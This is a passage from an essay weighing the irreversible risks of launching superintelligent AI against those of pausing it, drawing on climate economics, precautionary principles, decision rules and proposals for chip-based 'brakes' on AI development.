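| A leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The competitor is less careful |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Development moves to the military or to rival states |
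| Countries agree on a worldwide ban | The members lift it, or enforcement fails | Permanent relinquishment or a global police state |

A developer that pauses only until its lead runs out creates no new regulator, and its pause can hardly become permanent, because it loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor may agree to stop too. Bostrom observes that nobody is clearly ahead now and that any lead is a few months. Alexander considers having the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months or six. They would wait to pause until the last possible moment, when their researchers could use AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous but can think of no better plan if governments fail to agree on a global pause.

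A government can pause AI development for longer and is more likely to pause it for too long. Bostrom thinks much depends on how the moratorium begins. Officials who introduce one for technical reasons can lift it when those reasons no longer apply. That is harder for politicians who came to power through a mass movement against AI, because the movement may have made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Foreign competition puts pressure on a government that pauses alone to resume, and a worldwide ban would remove that pressure.

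An effective worldwide ban is the hardest form of delay to end because nobody could continue development outside it. Under the other two forms, if a developer or government stops for too long, someone else will eventually go ahead. This protects the world against permanent relinquishment, but it also limits how much time a pause can provide. A two-month delay for more testing is unlikely to become permanent, but anyone who wants a twenty-year delay probably needs a worldwide ban and has to explain what would end it.

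Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, which might suit American and Chinese projects that are about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Neither country would fall behind, and development could resume on an agreed date unless both chose to extend the pause. A pause of a few months would not give Lifland the time he thinks necessary, but the two countries would learn whether they could stop together and start again.

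## How to choose when both courses carry irreversible risks

Launching an AI system and pausing development can both do permanent harm, so asking which is irreversible is not enough to choose between them. Climate economists faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how much damage they will do. But a firm that replaces working machines with cleaner ones cannot get its money back if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait.

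### What climate economists found

Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) weighs two effects of expecting to learn more about warming. People may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but they may also want to spend less on equipment that could prove useless. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning favours lower emissions as long as firms can recover what they spend on cutting them. If they cannot recover all of it, faster learning can favour either lower or higher emissions.

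Ulph and Ulph (*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming fails the general conditions under which Epstein had proved that better information favours holding back. Economists therefore cannot assume that the irreversibility effect applies to the climate. Times Higher Education reported the brothers' controversial claim that cutting emissions immediately would be economically damaging, and that raising them might even be beneficial. This is possible because an irreversible step does harm only if people later want to undo more of it than they can. If bad news in twenty years would lead governments only to halve their emissions, it would matter little that they could not remove past emissions from the air.

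Pindyck's model shows how large the opposite effect can be. In one example, a government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock decays annually. If the annual damage per ton were certain to stay constant, the government should act whenever that damage was above $16. With moderate uncertainty about future damage, it should wait until the damage per ton reaches $32. At $20, acting now is worth $0.5 billion more than never acting, but keeping the option to act later is worth about $0.78 billion.

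Slower decay lowers the threshold for acting, because early action then prevents more lasting damage. Yet uncertainty can justify waiting even if the pollutant never decays. In another of Pindyck's examples, damage is completely irreversible, and a government that could predict the stock of pollution exactly should act at once, however small the stock. If its predictions are somewhat uncertain, it should wait until the stock reaches 6.7 million tons.

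This is because the policy commits the government to all of its future costs, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. Pindyck admits that treating all of a policy's costs as sunk may be extreme. He also mentions a model in which Kolstad found temporary emissions cuts better than permanent ones.

### How far the parallel holds

With AI, the large commitment is often on the other side. Launching a superintelligence could settle the future in one step, while postponing the launch by a year gives up one year's benefits and leaves the decision open. By Pindyck's reasoning, delay is then the better choice. But a worldwide enforcement regime, with inspectors, surveillance and perhaps threats of war, is also a large commitment. If another year of AI development adds only slightly to the danger, then by the same reasoning it is better to put off the regime until there is better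 evidence that the world needs it.

The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a much stronger argument for a short, renewable delay than for a permanent system of control. How strong it is in either case depends on whether AI development could pass a point of no return within the next year. Emissions do most of their damage gradually, so a government that acts a year late usually faces only slightly more warming. With AI, the same delay might do almost no harm, or the government might lose control of it permanently.

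Some climate models include a tipping point. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the sunk cost of policy often matters more than the irreversibility of the damage, and re-examines this for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe policy as guided by two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. For AI, these would be the level of capability at which a failure becomes irreversible and the amount of danger that justifies an expensive response. If the evidence for a response arrives only after the first threshold has been crossed, a government that waits for it will act too late. Whether the tipping point is avoidable matters just as much. If someone will certainly build dangerous AI anyway, a pause that makes nobody safer only postpones the disaster,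 and its sunk costs are wasted.

The comparison is weakest on the losses from delay. Firms in Pindyck's models lose mostly money, but deaths during an AI pause are a permanent loss of another kind. The models also require at least rough probabilities for each outcome, and many people doubt that anyone has them for AI.

### Precaution on both sides

A natural response to such doubt is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before they can prove it will happen. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle's strong form "leads in no direction at all", because inaction and regulation both create risks.

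According to the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harm. People do not fully understand the possible harm of training a superintelligence, or of setting up an international body with the power to stop everyone from training one, so the charter's wording would rule out both.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on new benefits, and they fear dangers that come easily to mind. Because 170,000 people already die each day, supporters of delay may give those deaths too little weight compared with a vivid story about rogue agents. Opponents can make the same kind of mistake by overlooking the slow loss of human influence, which is harder to picture than a race against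 China.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still defends special precautions against the worst outcomes, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And for some dangers, nobody can supply meaningful probabilities.

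This narrower principle rules out many objections to slowing AI, such as a bad year for investors, because they do not involve catastrophes. But permanent relinquishment, an entrenched police state and a war over enforcement are catastrophes, so anyone who applies the principle fairly has to guard against them too. Waiting may also affect these dangers differently. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that technical knowledge is relatively unlikely to get worse over time, whereas the concentration of power could easily worsen during a pause.

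### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it needs no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this is a poor rule in general. Someone following it would choose an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

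The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends the rule under four conditions, borrowing from John Rawls. He would use it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, could face unacceptable results from the other options, and consider only realistic outcomes.

AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities. Surveys of researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, and Irving says 50% to admit that the question is open. Nearly everyone finds extinction and permanent tyranny unacceptable. People disagree more about whether these outcomes are realistic, although the agent incidents of 2026 make a loss of control harder to dismiss. Anyone who considers such scenarios realistic on incomplete evidence should also consider a permanent pause realistic, since some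 moratoriums have lasted for decades.

Critics of delay deny that people care little about the gains. A patient with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about a cure, and Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life would tempt many healthy people too. In a reply described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gains can outweigh them. Extinction is plausibly one of these, but anyone who believed that no gains could outweigh it would have to refuse a cure for every disease if the cure carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and few people would. The condition is easier to defend for a short delay, which gives up only a few years of the gains, than for permanent relinquishment, which gives up all of them.

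Gardiner's rule also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. A pause does not, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still destroy civilisation during it. If every option could end in catastrophe, comparing worst cases does not help much.

Even without those dangers, maximin supports giving up AI rather than delaying it. The table applies maximin and a rival rule, minimax regret, to the earlier example, in which success is worth 100, disaster is worth −100 and waiting a year subtracts 5. Under minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best they could have done.

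| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Wait a year for a perfect warning | 95 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who follows maximin never launches, because waiting loses 5 if the system turns out to be dangerous. Someone who follows minimax regret waits, but only if the warning is perfect. If a dangerous system might pass the test, the worst result of waiting is −105, and its largest regret rises to 105. Waiting then ranks last under both rules, however unlikely the mistake is, because neither rule uses probabilities.

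A rule that gives the worst case extra weight, but not all the weight, avoids this. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to modify arguments like Gardiner's to support such rules, and grounds them in aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. One simple version starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. Launching now at a 20% risk is then worth −100 + 0.8² × 200 = 28. Waiting for warnings that catch half of the bad cases is worth 40, and never launching is worth 0. With ordinary averages, waiting beats launching by only 65 to 60, so the extra caution strengthens the case for delay without justifying relinquishment. The rule still requires at least rough probabilities.

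*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, doubts that his principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and finds a better match in a collection of navigation practices. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps well away from the rocks, instead of comparing worst cases and staying in port forever. Pacing AI development is closer to these practices than to maximin.

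### Would the argument delay every large change?

Barnett objected that a general wish to preserve option value would have been a reason to delay the industrial revolution. Kaplan answered that people at the time probably could not have used the knowledge gained by waiting, but that delay might have been right if they could have. Kaplan added that industrialisation going well overall does not show that caution would have been a mistake given what people knew beforehand.

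This answer includes an unnecessary concession. The asymmetry concerns changes whose failure could leave nobody able to try again, and industrialisation was not such a change. It caused enormous suffering, but it spread from country to country over more than a century, and people could correct much of the harm. Britain's Parliament, for example, restricted child labour in 1833 after seeing what factories did to children. If British industry had failed completely, people elsewhere could have tried something different.

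Even a possible danger to all life need not justify a long delay if people can quickly settle whether the danger is real. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Long before anyone had a bomb to test, their calculations showed that this was practically impossible. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

Barnett can reply that AI is more like industrialisation than a burning atmosphere, because people will deploy it widely and fix its faults as they appear. He may be right, but then he disagrees with supporters of delay about what AI is like, and he no longer needs to claim that their argument would have stopped the steam engine.

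The objection remains useful as a warning, because with enough imagination people can describe a final catastrophe for almost any new technology. Supporters of delay therefore need a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, worries that advice to slow down and become wiser "can always too easily sound reasonable in theory" while people neglect its downsides. He still considers AI an "importantly unusual case". He thinks people's general opinions about regulation should count for something, but that the possibility of human extinction is a reason to judge AI separately.

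### The reversal test

People on either side may also be attached to the status quo simply because it is familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred the combination they already had, as did about 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% in each group chose what the other group had.

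To detect this kind of bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would favor a change in the opposite direction. For example, someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent is asked whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is about right. *Reversal test* quotes the paper's argument that only a few of the many possible levels can be the best one, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were among them.

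Barnett and Lifland both pass this test on the speed of AI progress, because Barnett wants it to be faster and Lifland wants it to be slower. The test is harder for someone who opposes both a slowdown and a speed-up. The present speed depends on chip factories, investors and competition, which have little to do with how fast researchers learn to control AI, and nobody chose it for its safety. Suppose chips had improved more slowly and AI were advancing at half its present speed. Anyone who would then refuse to double the speed because of the extra danger should ask why it would be wrong to halve today's speed.

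One good reason to keep the current speed of AI development is that changing it brings burdens of its own. A world that had always developed AI slowly would not have needed a treaty or inspectors to slow it down. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify preferring the status quo, and their reversal test only requires those people to give a reason.

The test can also be awkward for supporters of a pause if it is applied to how capable AI systems are instead of how fast they improve. Most supporters want to stop near the present level, but few want to destroy existing systems, so they need to explain why the present level would happen to be the best one. They can answer that millions of people have used today's systems, while nobody has experience with much stronger ones. This gives them a reason to stop near the present level and learn more, without claiming that it is ideal. They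 can also point out that people could later raise a level that proved too low but might not be able to lower one that proved too high. These arguments justify a pause while people are still learning, but not a permanent limit at the 2026 level.

### Building the brakes

People who disagree about whether to slow AI might still agree to make slowing it possible. Sunstein similarly recommends that regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" to prevent those harms later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares at a fixed price without having to buy them.

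Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes is an option of this kind. He argues that some people admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing AI, yet oppose any effort to slow it. For those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He also thinks political support for restraint might change drastically as AI transforms people's lives. If that support came suddenly, governments without working tools might waste it on badly designed rules.

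The most promising tools concern computing power. Governments could keep a register of large data centres and inspect them. Carlsmith mentions proposals for chips that reveal their location, connect only to approved machines or measure how much work they do. Laws could let a regulator stop a dangerous project, and rival countries could agree in advance on how to verify a halt.

Building these tools does not require anyone to slow down, so someone can reject a pause and still want the brakes. In the example, suppose competition will force the developers to launch in a year even if researchers warn them that the system is dangerous. The launch is then worth 60, leaving out the loss from the year's delay, which occurs in any case. If the warnings catch half of the bad cases and brakes let the developers act on them, the average rises to 70. Even warnings that catch only a tenth of the bad cases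 would add 2, although waiting a year just to get them would be a mistake.

To have this option, people would have to pay for the tools and trust whoever controls them. A government that can switch off dangerous training runs can probably switch off its critics' computers too. Suppose misuse of the brakes would lead to permanent tyranny, valued at −100. The brakes that raise the average from 60 to 70 are then worth building only if the chance of such misuse is below about 6%. If officials would heed only half of the warnings, the limit is about 3%. Brakes could also make developers reckless, just as drivers who trust their brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

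Some tools are much easier to give up than others. A government can close a register or dismiss inspectors within months. It cannot remove a mandatory remote shut-off from chips already made, but most of those chips will be obsolete within a decade. Surveillance of researchers would be harder to undo, because the agency that ran it would keep its files and have an interest in its own survival. Even a power that a government gives up may be easy to revive. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France, abolished it in 1816 and brought it back in 1842.

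That is a reason to begin with chips. But chip controls do not stop progress in algorithms, and Carlsmith fears that governments unable to check each other's research would continue the race in secret. He compares this to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years while bound by it.

Governments could also steer AI development instead of stopping it. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to avoid systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build more limited tools. Such tools might deliver many of the medical benefits that a pause would postpone, while leaving the choice about superintelligence for later. Carlsmith suspects this would mean giving up more than Aguirre suggests, and sees the approach as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence, not a permanent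 substitute for it.

Failing to develop the ability to slow AI is also hard to reverse. Once dangerous systems can run on ordinary computers, no government will be able to create that ability, however strong the evidence for using it. People who are undecided about slowing AI therefore cannot indefinitely postpone deciding whether to develop the ability to do so.
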